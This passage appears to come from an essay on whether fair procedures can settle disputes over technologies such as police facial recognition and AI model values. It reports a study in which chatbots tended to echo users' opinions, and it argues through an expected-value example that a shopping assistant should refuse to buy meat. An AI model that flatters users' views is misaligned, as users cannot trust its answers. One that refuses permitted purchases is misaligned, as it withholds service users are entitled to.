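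Schuster and Kilov's argument about epistemic reasons seems hard to answer, since no training method makes a disputed moral claim more certain than the arguments for it do. The lack of political reasons looks easier to fix. If the people affected had a fair say in choosing the principles, those who lost the argument would have some reason to accept the result.

### Seven choices in designing a procedure

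"A fair say" can mean many things, so the organiser of a procedural test has to make several choices.

| Step | Options | What depends on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Volunteers, a random sample, or delegates from affected groups | Whether people with strong views crowd out the rest |
| Who frames the question | The body that wants the technology, an independent chair, or the participants | Whether "not at all" is a possible answer |
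| What information they get | One side's briefing, or evidence that both sides have checked | Whether participants judge the actual use |
| The decision rule | Majority, larger majority, consensus, or advice to a minister | Who can block a proposal |
| Published reasons | The result alone, or the result with replies to objections | Whether the losers can find a mistake |
| Appeal | To the same body, or to an independent one | Whether anyone will correct a mistake |
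| Review date | A fixed date, or none | Whether the decision outlives its evidence |

The framing of the question and the decision rule can affect the outcome as much as people's opinions do. For example, 100 residents might rank three policies for police cameras: current use, use only on specific intelligence, and a ban.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
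| 40 | Current use | Intelligence only | Ban |
| 35 | Ban | Intelligence only | Current use |
| 25 | Intelligence only | Ban | Current use |

If the policy with the most first choices wins, the police carry on as they are, with 40 votes. If the top two go to a run-off, the 25 residents who wanted "intelligence only" switch to a ban, which wins by 60 to 40. If the organiser compares the policies in pairs, "intelligence only" beats current use by 60 to 40 and a ban by 65 to 35. If the rule is consensus, no policy wins, so the police keep doing whatever they did before. The residents' opinions are the same in every case, so an organiser who knows them can choose the result by choosing the rule. That is a good reason to fix the rule before anyone takes a poll.

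### Four conditions from health care

The best-tested checklist for a fair decision comes from medicine. In the 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin studied how American health insurers decided which new treatments to pay for. Patients and insurers could agree that money was limited and still disagree about whether to spend it on a small chance of saving one person or on modest relief for hundreds. Daniels and Sabin did not think philosophers had a principle precise enough to settle such cases. In 1997 they proposed four conditions instead, under the name "accountability for reasonableness":

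- Publicity: the decision and the reasons for it are open to the public.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on how to meet varied needs with limited resources.
- Revision and appeals: people can challenge a decision, and the decision-makers can change it in light of new evidence or arguments.
- Enforcement: someone makes sure that the decision-makers meet the other three conditions.

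The conditions do not require the public to take part in the decision, so they cover the later steps of a procedure better than the earlier ones.

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments are worth their cost, works in much this way. It publishes its reasoning, invites comments on drafts and has an appeal panel. A dispute over Alzheimer's drugs shows what publicity can require. In 2006 NICE restricted several of these drugs to patients at the moderate stage of the disease, relying partly on a computer model of costs and benefits. It gave the drug company Eisai a version of the model that the company could read but not run. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled this unfair because Eisai could not test how the result changed with the assumptions. Similarly, people cannot check what the cameras added if the police force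 publishes an arrest total without the other figures they need.

The conditions have been harder to meet where institutions are weaker. Researchers introduced them in one district each of Kenya, Tanzania and Zambia. In the Tanzanian district, Mbarali, Stephen Maluka and colleagues reported in 2011 that the approach had strengthened transparency, accountability and the involvement of different groups. But the district had little freedom to set its own priorities, which limits how useful a fair procedure can be. Money from the central government also arrived late and unpredictably, and few members of the public knew about the process.

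Hospitals in richer countries had a different problem. Jennifer Gibson, Douglas Martin and Peter Singer studied priority-setting in a Canadian hospital and found that some participants had much more influence than others. In 2005 they proposed a fifth condition, empowerment, which requires organisers to reduce such differences. All this evidence comes from case studies, which can show whether participants found a process more open but not whether it led to better decisions about care.

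### The British consultation on facial recognition

The British government recently put a contested technology, police use of biometrics, through a procedure of this general kind. Ministers wanted a law written specifically for the technology. The *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), run by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, was open from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. The Home Office admitted that a Croydon resident who wanted to understand the basis for the cameras on the high street would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, national police guidance and local documents.

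EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the Home Office received 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 emails, and did not treat them as representative of public opinion. That was right, because people who answer a consultation are self-selected. To find out what the wider public thought, the Home Office used a representative survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales and held separate discussions with under-represented groups.

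The consultation paper reports that two in three people support police use of facial recognition, though many worry about misuse and false identification. Support depends on how the technology is used and how the question is worded. In Home Office research, 97 per cent thought it at least sometimes acceptable for police to use retrospective facial recognition, which searches for a face in recorded images after a crime. Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, describes polling which found that most Londoners had concerns about the technology, including errors, racial bias and privacy. These results are consistent, since a person can support the technology and still worry about it.

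One of the main disagreements among the organisations that responded was whether police should have the technology at all. Privacy International (2026), a campaign group, wanted the government to consider first whether to deploy such tools or use less intrusive means, and to ban those that pose too grave a harm. *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), from the data protection regulator, the ICO, instead supports responsible police use as long as it is lawful, proportionate and transparent, with effective safeguards. The civil liberties group Liberty argued for a model inspired by the EU's AI Act and its risk classes.

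The other disagreement was about whom the law should bind. The government had proposed to cover only law enforcement organisations. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wanted the law to cover every public body engaged in law enforcement, including local councils and the benefits department. Page, in *Two cameras, two rules*, called the consultation narrowly framed and argued for consistent standards for the police and private companies that scan faces in public. Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner, complained in *Why the latest consultation on UK police biometrics watchdog leaves too many* that the proposed regulator would oversee "some uses of some biometrics for some law enforcement purposes".

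### The government's answer

The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published on 4 November, promises a law that gives the police and other public bodies specific powers and duties. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of the existing overseers. The accompanying Home Office release, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), adds that this body could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a police force using the technology. The government also plans a binding code of practice for police, a separate code for businesses such as shops, and independent testing for bias by age, gender and race.

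The new law is also meant to ensure that police use facial recognition only when officers believe wanted people "could be present in an area". But with a watchlist of more than 15,000 people, one of them could plausibly be on almost any busy street. How much the rule restricts the police will depend on what the code requires officers to know.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan, although the new body will probably absorb his office. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he calls live facial recognition intrusive and in direct conflict with fundamental rights, and supports clear legislation to reduce that risk. He lists seven matters on which the consultation response lacks detail, including how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, who will decide whether a particular tool works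 and is acceptable, how the code for businesses will be enforced, and whether the watchdog will have enough money and staff. He expects the details when the government presents its Police Reform Bill to Parliament.

### Scoring it on the checklist

| Condition | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Partly met | The government published its proposals and survey, but answered about six months late |
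| Relevance | Partly met | Both sides accept safety, privacy and bias as relevant, but the paper assumed that use would grow |
| Revision and appeals | Partly met | Ministers widened the law's scope; people wrongly stopped still rely on existing complaints and the courts |
| Enforcement | Not yet met | The watchdog is only a proposal |

The score for publicity reflects timing as well as content. The Home Office promised a response within 12 weeks and took about 38. It also gave people uneven information at the start. The minister's foreword cites the Met's 962 arrests, but not the three million faces scanned to make them or the number of false alerts.

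On relevance, the consultation paper starts from the position that police need a new framework to use the technology "at significantly greater scale", then asks when its use would be necessary and proportionate. People who thought the police should not have it could say so in the comments, but a procedure that treated this as an open question would have first asked whether the police should have the technology at all. Ministers could fairly reply that voters elected them to make that choice and that a representative survey found majority support, though respondents who have not heard the arguments on both sides are giving a first reaction.

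The change in scope is the best evidence that the responses mattered. In December 2025 the government proposed a law for law enforcement organisations only. The November plan also covers other public bodies and promises a binding code for businesses, much as critics had asked. This is what a working procedure would produce, although it does not prove that the responses caused the change.

Meanwhile, police use of live facial recognition grew. Ten forces had used it when the consultation opened, and the Met's fixed cameras in Croydon operated throughout the consultation. On 26 January 2026, with more than two weeks left to respond, the government announced a major expansion. Liberty (2026) accused it of "undermining its own consultation". The government has since described an £11 million investment to triple the number of camera vans. In September Cambridgeshire Police defended their first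 use of the technology, scanning 56,000 faces in Peterborough (Elworthy 2026, *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough*). By October the immigration authorities had their own rules for live deployments, covering watchlists and accuracy thresholds (McConvey 2026, *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*).

The growth continued after the response. On 20 November Big Brother Watch (2026) reported that 100 Met officers were trying out handheld devices that identify a person on the spot. The group says Black and Asian people made up almost a quarter of those scanned with this tool in South Wales but only 7 per cent of the population.

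The police broke no rule by carrying on, since the High Court upheld the Met's policy in April. A trial can also provide evidence for a good decision, though the Croydon pilot provided little. But expansion changes the choice the public is supposed to make. Once forces have bought vans and trained officers, refusing the technology is harder than it was when the consultation opened, even though the arguments for refusing it are no weaker. Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026) reports that the Scottish government, by contrast, intends to make sure that police use is lawful before any deployment starts.

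### Experiments with public input

Asking the public to write the rules for an AI system is a newer idea, and early experiments had promising results. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults what principles a chatbot should follow. The participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on one another's statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a "public constitution" and trained a model on it, a method they called Collective Constitutional AI. The public constitution overlapped by roughly half with the one Anthropic's staff had written. The public model showed less bias across nine social categories than a model trained on the company's constitution, and did about as well in language and mathematics.

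Polis divides participants into groups that vote alike, and the researchers favoured statements with support in every group. Leaving out a small correction for groups with few votes, the measure of consensus for two groups is:

C = P1 × P2

P1 and P2 are the shares of each group that agree with the statement. Suppose one group has 800 members and the other 200. A statement with 90 per cent support in the large group and 30 per cent in the small group has 78 per cent support overall, but its C is only 0.27. A statement with 75 per cent support in each group has a C of about 0.56, so it ranks higher despite having less support overall. Ranking by C protects minorities from being outvoted, but it also removes the questions on which the groups are split, such as whether a chatbot should put the common good above individual liberty. The public constitution therefore gives the least guidance on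 the disputes that most need a procedural test.

Researchers at Google DeepMind addressed disagreement more directly with the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024. People in small groups in Britain each wrote down an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted a statement that the whole group might endorse, the participants criticised it, and the model revised it. More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, and the revised statements took account of the minority's criticisms.

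The machine's name overstates how closely its method follows Habermas's principle. The principle's central requirement is that people answer one another's objections, and the participants never talked to each other. The 56 per cent preference is only slightly above an even split, though matching a human mediator at all is notable for a machine. The machine may be most useful for finding wording that people can agree on, as the diplomats in Vienna did.

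Later work makes more modest claims about what public input achieves. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should respond to sensitive requests, and compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how the models should behave. The participants largely agreed with the document, and the company changed some passages where they did not. OpenAI's staff decided which changes to make, so the process met the condition for revision on Daniels and Sabin's checklist but not the one for enforcement.

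People may also be unwilling to take part in a procedure that a machine runs. In a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, published in 2025, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch told some participants about public discussions in which AI would do tasks such as moderating, and told others that humans would do them. Those who read about AI were less willing to join and expected a lower-quality discussion. The participants were judging a description, and people who had used such a system might feel differently. But a procedure draws its authority partly from people's willingness to join it, and an organiser who uses AI to reach more people could end up with a less representative group.

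Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, question whether collecting many views is enough. A model may represent all sides across millions of conversations and still tell each user what they already believe. They want a model to state the limits of any view it gives, to point out when a user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones, and to change its position only for good reasons. Their score distinguishes changes prompted by a new argument from changes prompted by the user's insistence. In a small test on contested questions, with 198 cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 for GPT-4o, both models tended to follow the user's opinion and scored low on changing their position for good reasons.

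Newer models have since replaced both, and the test was too small to show how common the fault is. Vishwarupe and colleagues also accept that somebody has to decide what counts as a good reason, so the score itself needs a fair procedure. Their criticism still applies to any plan to let the public set a model's values. A company could hold a fair vote on how its chatbot should discuss religious cartoons, publish the result and train the model on it. If the chatbot then agreed with a believer in one conversation and a cartoonist in the next, neither would learn what the vote had decided.

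## How a procedural test fails, and how to check it

A chatbot that agrees with everyone makes a fair vote pointless after it has been held. A vote can also fail earlier if people dispute its rules, some of those affected can't take part, or the majority chooses something that no vote could make right. An observer can often spot these problems without taking a side on the technology.

### Disagreement about the rules

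People who disagree about police cameras have reason to disagree about how to decide on them too. In the example of 100 residents and three policies, one voting rule kept the cameras and another banned them, so each camp could say that the rule favouring it was the fair one. They could vote on the rule, but that vote would also need a rule, and so on. Majority rule is not an obvious place to stop. The political philosopher Robert Goodin points out in *Democratically Binding* (2011) that there are good democratic reasons to require more than a majority to change a constitution. There are also good reasons to let a minority of lawmakers force a recorded vote, so that the public can see how each member voted.

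Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, call this the bootstrapping problem. They examine how far democracy can justify the rules that a company builds into an AI model. That question is about who chooses the rules, and they think Schuster and Kilov confused it with how engineers build the rules in when they faulted crowdsourcing, human feedback and constitutional AI. A company can use any of these methods with rules chosen by experts or by the public.

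In their view, the strongest argument for giving the public a say in a model's rules is that it prevents unjustified coercion. Supporters have to show that the rules can coerce users, that this would be wrong without a democratic process, that such a process would justify it, and that experts could not justify it instead. As with the protest flyer, a refusal coerces users only if they can't go elsewhere. An AI shopping assistant that won't buy meat, for example, coerces people only if it is the only practical way to shop. Keeping several differently trained assistants on the market would therefore protect users as well as a vote would, whoever wrote the rules.

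Experts might also handle moral doubt by weighting each moral theory by how likely it is to be true. Suppose they think it 70 per cent likely that buying meat is harmless, in which case refusing is a loss of 1 unit to the user, and 30 per cent likely that buying it is a wrong equal to a loss of 10 units. Buying then has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3 units, and refusing has one of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The assistant should therefore refuse, although the experts think buying meat is probably harmless. The user can still ask who chose the 10, so the experts face a regress too.

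Democracy has a further difficulty in that the rules everyone could accept may be too minimal to govern an AI system, and adding rules that some people could not accept brings back the coercion. Steingrüber and Baum present these as problems that supporters must solve, not as refutations. They conclude that experts alone or the public alone may not be enough, and they favour combining the two, with safeguards against AI monopolies.

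The regress stops if something other than a vote justifies voting. Laura Valentini argues in *Who Should Decide?* (2024) that people should adopt democratic institutions where they serve values such as equality, peace and respect for fundamental rights. David Estlund adds in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that a justification need not satisfy everybody. Someone who thinks their own race is entitled to rule will reject equal votes, but that objection carries no moral weight. Both replies rest on a moral claim, so a procedural test is not morally neutral. But people who argue about cameras are much less likely to dispute that everyone counts equally than to dispute the cameras.

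One should be suspicious when people prefer different decision rules for different issues. To check for this, each side can say before a poll whether it would accept the same rule on a question it expects to lose. For example, believers who want a two-thirds majority to be required before an image generator may mock their prophet should accept the same threshold for mocking atheists.

### People without a vote

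A vote cannot settle who should vote, because somebody has to draw up the list of voters first. Philosophers call this the boundary problem. *Democracy for the 21th Century* (2015) uses Northern Ireland as an example. A peace treaty could go to the voters of Northern Ireland, of the whole United Kingdom or of the whole island, and each electorate might vote differently.

Goodin's solution is to include everyone whose interests any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect. He counts possible decisions because who is affected depends on what the voters decide. Tourists, for example, get scanned only if a town approves cameras, so nobody could list the people actually affected until after the vote. Under his rule, the electorate for almost every decision would be worldwide.

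Goodin argues that including unaffected people does no harm, since they would vote at random and make no difference. That is doubtful when the affected group is small. Suppose 1,000 residents vote 550 to 450 against cameras on their high street, and a million people elsewhere each vote by tossing a coin. The coin-tossers' margin would be random, with a standard deviation of 1,000 votes. That is ten times the residents' margin of 100, so the residents' majority would lose about 46 per cent of the time.

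Goodin offers a more workable version in a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024). Electorates follow borders because living close together used to be a good sign that people would affect one another often and deeply, but it is now less reliable. He would leave local matters to local voters and create a higher tier, with limited powers, in which everyone affected across borders elects representatives. Croydon could then decide about its cameras, while the rules for a chatbot with users in a hundred countries would go to the higher tier.

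Valentini objects that being affected by a decision does not always entitle someone to a vote on it. She borrows the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of a rejected suitor, who may be heartbroken but has no say in whom the other person marries. Likewise, police cameras affect a man wanted for assault more than anyone else, but few people would say he should help decide where they go. People in such positions are often owed consideration instead of a vote. Valentini doubts that any general principle determines who should vote, since that depends on the purpose of each practice. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* makes the related criticism that Goodin's broad reading of the principle is the only coherent one but cannot draw boundaries, which was the principle's purpose.

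Future people can't vote under any of these proposals. Goodin suggests guardians, like those who act for young children, and says a guardian needs to know the other person's interests and be willing to put them first. Parents usually manage this for their children. Editing an embryo's genes is a harder case, because the parents want the edit and their interests may differ from those of the child and its descendants. A separate guardian would help with the conflict of interest, but would still have to guess what people several generations later would want.

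An organiser can make two lists, one of the people the technology will burden and one of the people who may vote. Live facial recognition for immigration enforcement would do badly on this check, because many of the people it is meant to find have no vote in Britain. A group only on the first list should at least get a representative who can object on the record, and voters should be slower to approve anything that group could never undo.

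### A fair vote for persecution

Suppose a country debates freely, holds an honest referendum in which everyone votes, and passes a law requiring members of one religion to carry phones that report their location. On a purely procedural view, the law is legitimate because the vote was fair.

Estlund's main objection to this view is that a coin toss is also fair. It gives everyone an equal chance of changing the result, since nobody can change it, and it is cheaper than an election. Nobody would accept government by coin toss, so people must want more than fairness from a vote. In *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority* (1997), he argues that adding a proper debate doesn't solve the problem, because people could still draw lots afterwards among the proposals that had any supporters, and that would be just as fair. If debate matters, it must be because it leads to better decisions.

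A defender of pure fairness can answer that a vote, unlike a coin toss, picks what most people think best. This explains why people prefer voting, but it gives the tracked minority no reason to put up with a law whose only merit is that most people wanted it.

Estlund's own view, epistemic proceduralism, is that a decision gets its authority from a procedure that tends to find right answers, whether or not it found one this time. He compares it to a jury trial. A jailer should not free a prisoner because he privately thinks the jury was wrong, but if juries decided by rolling dice, it is hard to see why he should care about the verdict. A procedure only has to do better than chance and be the best of those acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Estlund concedes that some experts might decide better, but denies that being right would by itself entitle them to rule.

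He does not rely on Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about large groups. If each voter has a 51 per cent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, independently of the others, a majority of 1,000 voters is right about 73 per cent of the time and a majority of 10,000 about 98 per cent. But if a common prejudice lowers each voter's chance to 49 per cent, the majority of 10,000 is right about 2 per cent of the time, so the theorem gives a persecuted minority no reason to trust the majority. Steingrüber and Baum add that real voters almost never meet the theorem's conditions, and that a panel of experts could appeal to it too.

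Estlund argues that an unfair tax can bind the people who pay it, but that some laws have no authority even if they are passed properly. One example is a law that takes the vote from a minority, because it destroys the democracy that produced it. Another is a law that punishes criminals by boiling them in oil, though this has nothing to do with democracy. Estlund says the limits on such laws come from morality in general and offers no theory of where they lie. The tracking law partly resembles the first example, since people may avoid political meetings if the state follows them. But it would be just as wrong if none of them cared about politics, so the main objection to it, like the objection to boiling criminals in oil, depends on moral limits that Estlund does not explain.

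Estlund knows of no serious argument that a truly proper procedure would never produce an atrocious law. People can usually find a defect in the procedure behind such a law, but they can find one in almost any procedure.

The tracking law burdens a fixed group that most voters will never join, which is a typical warning sign. To check the procedure itself, Estlund suggests asking how well it avoids six disasters that are bad on every reasonable view: war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide. A technology regulator could do the same on a smaller scale by getting supporters and opponents to agree on a few clear failures, such as jailing someone because of a false match, and then counting how often they happen.

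### Votes that do not add up

Even people who accept a voting rule may get a worse result by voting than by staying at home. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which applies voting theory to the shared control of AI systems, calls this the no-show paradox. In the example of the 100 residents, the ban beat current use by 60 to 40 in the run-off. If 16 of the 40 residents who like the cameras had stayed at home, current use would have received only 24 first choices and dropped out. Its remaining supporters would have switched to "intelligence only", which would have beaten the ban by 49 to 35. By voting for the cameras, those 16 residents helped to get them banned. In this case, the organiser can avoid the paradox by comparing the policies in pairs.

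Changing the rule does not help with the problem that the economist Amartya Sen described in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). He showed that a minimal personal right can conflict with the Pareto principle, the idea that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) retells his example of a prude, a lewd man and one copy of a scandalous book. For a more realistic case, suppose a clinic offers one free genetic test to a brother and sister, Ben and Anna. Anna dreads the result and would rather nobody took the test. If one of them must, she would rather it were her, because she trusts herself to keep the result secret and doesn't trust Ben. Ben wants somebody to take it, ideally Anna, because she has children.

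| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Nobody tested | Anna tested | Ben tested |
| Ben | Anna tested | Ben tested | Nobody tested |

Give each of them just one right, to decide whether to take the test rather than have nobody take it:

- Anna's right puts "nobody tested" above "Anna tested".
- Ben's right puts "Ben tested" above "nobody tested".
- Both of them prefer "Anna tested" to "Ben tested", so the Pareto principle puts it higher.

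The three rankings form a cycle. If Anna takes the test, it is against her will. If nobody takes it, someone has stopped Ben from learning about his own body. If Ben takes it, both of them would have preferred that Anna take it.

They could make a deal in which Anna takes the test and Ben gives up his turn. Both prefer that to Ben's taking it, but Anna would still rather back out, and nobody should force her to have a medical test to keep a bargain. Another solution is to ignore preferences about other people's lives, which would leave Ben tested and Anna not. That is right when neighbours object to someone's sexual AI companion, but less clearly right here, because Ben's genes reveal a good deal about his sister's.

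Hoping that such preferences are rare doesn't help much either. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, which uses a related account of freedom, finds that such escapes from the conflict are not easily available. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the conflict can also arise when people describe the same events differently. An organiser can at least find the conflict in advance by marking which matters belong to one person alone and then checking whether a unanimous wish depends on what people want for somebody else.

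The conflict cannot arise when everyone concerned prefers an option and every authority permits it. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, therefore use such cases as one of four tests of AI agents. None of the nine leading models they tested behaved coherently across three simulated jobs. Rewording a situation without changing its moral content shifted how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points. An agent this inconsistent can't be trusted to carry out a decision, however fairly people reached it.

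### The categories on the form

An organiser can shape the result through the categories on a form as well as through the question and the voting rule. In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) distinguishes supplying data from having procedural standing (the ability to influence, contest, revise or appeal decisions about a system, including decisions about its categories).

His examples come from his own related projects on city streets, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. In one, people from 30 community organisations produced 634 ideas about good public spaces, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety and inclusivity. Participants then compared pairs of generated images 37,710 times, and the project used majority votes to turn the comparisons into training targets. People often judged neither image better. If 30 people prefer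 the first image, 25 prefer the second and 45 have no preference, a majority vote records a win for the first and drops the most common answer.

In another project, 12 people rated 60 locations for inclusivity, and researchers applied the resulting model to about 45,000 street photographs. Participants linked inclusivity to acceptance and belonging, among other things, but a model that uses only photographs may give high scores to streets that look attractive. In a third project, 12 people labelled 100 street scenes, and they disagreed so much on some questions that there was no reliable answer to score a model against.

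A form about religious cartoons can do the same if it offers only the boxes "criticises a belief" and "insults a person". Some believers, like those Mahmood described, experience an insult to the Prophet as an injury to themselves. They can vote, but only by accepting a distinction that rules out their complaint.

Nobody can count anything without categories, though. Mushkani accepts this, and objects only when organisers treat the categories as neutral, erase known disagreement and give the people affected no way to revise them. He also warns that endless consultation wears people out, especially if they are unpaid. The quickest check is to ask the organiser for one category that participants changed and one objection that a named official had to answer. If the organiser can produce neither, the consultation gave participants no power.

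### A short list of rights, and a vote on the rest

Most of these failures suggest the same remedy, which is to list a few rights that no procedure may override and use a fair procedure for everything else. The list would include the absolute rights, such as freedom from torture, and the rights to speak, to vote and to have equal standing. Both Estlund and Goodin accept that some matters should not be decided by vote.

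The argument for including speech and equal standing starts from the procedure itself. A vote has authority over the losers because they could take part on equal terms. They could not if the majority could silence them or take away their votes, so a vote to do either undermines its own authority. Goodin counts freedom of political speech and freedom from intimidation at the polls among the conditions of a fair election. The argument also applies to some uses of technology. If police cameras identify everyone at a protest against police cameras, some opponents will stay away, and the decision to keep the cameras becomes less fair.

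This argument does not support the whole list. Experiments on unwilling prisoners would be wrong even in a country where prisoners had every political right. Estlund doubts that religious freedom, or protection from extravagant punishments, is merely part of majority rule. A defender of the list has to acknowledge that those rights need their own moral defence.

| Use | What the list decides | What the procedure decides |
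|---|---|---|
| Brain implants tested on unwilling prisoners | Forbidden | Nothing |
| Phones that track one religion's members | Forbidden | Nothing |
| Police cameras at political protests | Disputed | The rules, if the list allows them |
| Police cameras on shopping streets | No targeting of opponents | Whether, where and how police use them |
| Religious cartoons from an image generator | Equal treatment of believers and non-believers | Whether to draw them at all |
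| Embryo editing | Disputed | Everything, if embryos are not on the list |

The main objection to the proposal comes from the two disputed rows. People disagree about what belongs on the list, and somebody has to decide. If the majority decides, the list protects nobody from the majority. If judges decide, an unelected few settle the hardest questions. Waldron objects to letting judges decide, but according to *Who Should Decide?*, Ronald Dworkin thinks it can be democratic if the judges promote equality, and Corey Brettschneider considers it always a democratic loss but sometimes a justified one. Valentini thinks the useful question is which arrangement better protects equality, stability and human rights in a particular country.

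The first reply to the objection is that disagreement about borderline cases doesn't make the clear ones doubtful. People who can't agree whether cameras at protests belong on the list can still agree that torture does. Another is that disputed rights can be partly protected. Estlund mentions the American constitution, which voters' representatives can amend, but only with difficulty. But a high threshold, like a consensus rule, favours whatever already exists. If the residents needed a two-thirds majority to change the policy, the 60 out of 100 who prefer a ban to current use could not remove the cameras.

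A shorter list is easier to accept, but it leaves more to be decided by vote. For someone who believes an embryo is a person, that is a serious loss, because the list is meant to protect persons from majorities. Her opponents cannot show her that she is wrong, but adding embryos to the list would impose her view on them. They can give reasons, let her argue for a change and set a date for the next vote, but she may reasonably reply that this won't help embryos destroyed before then.
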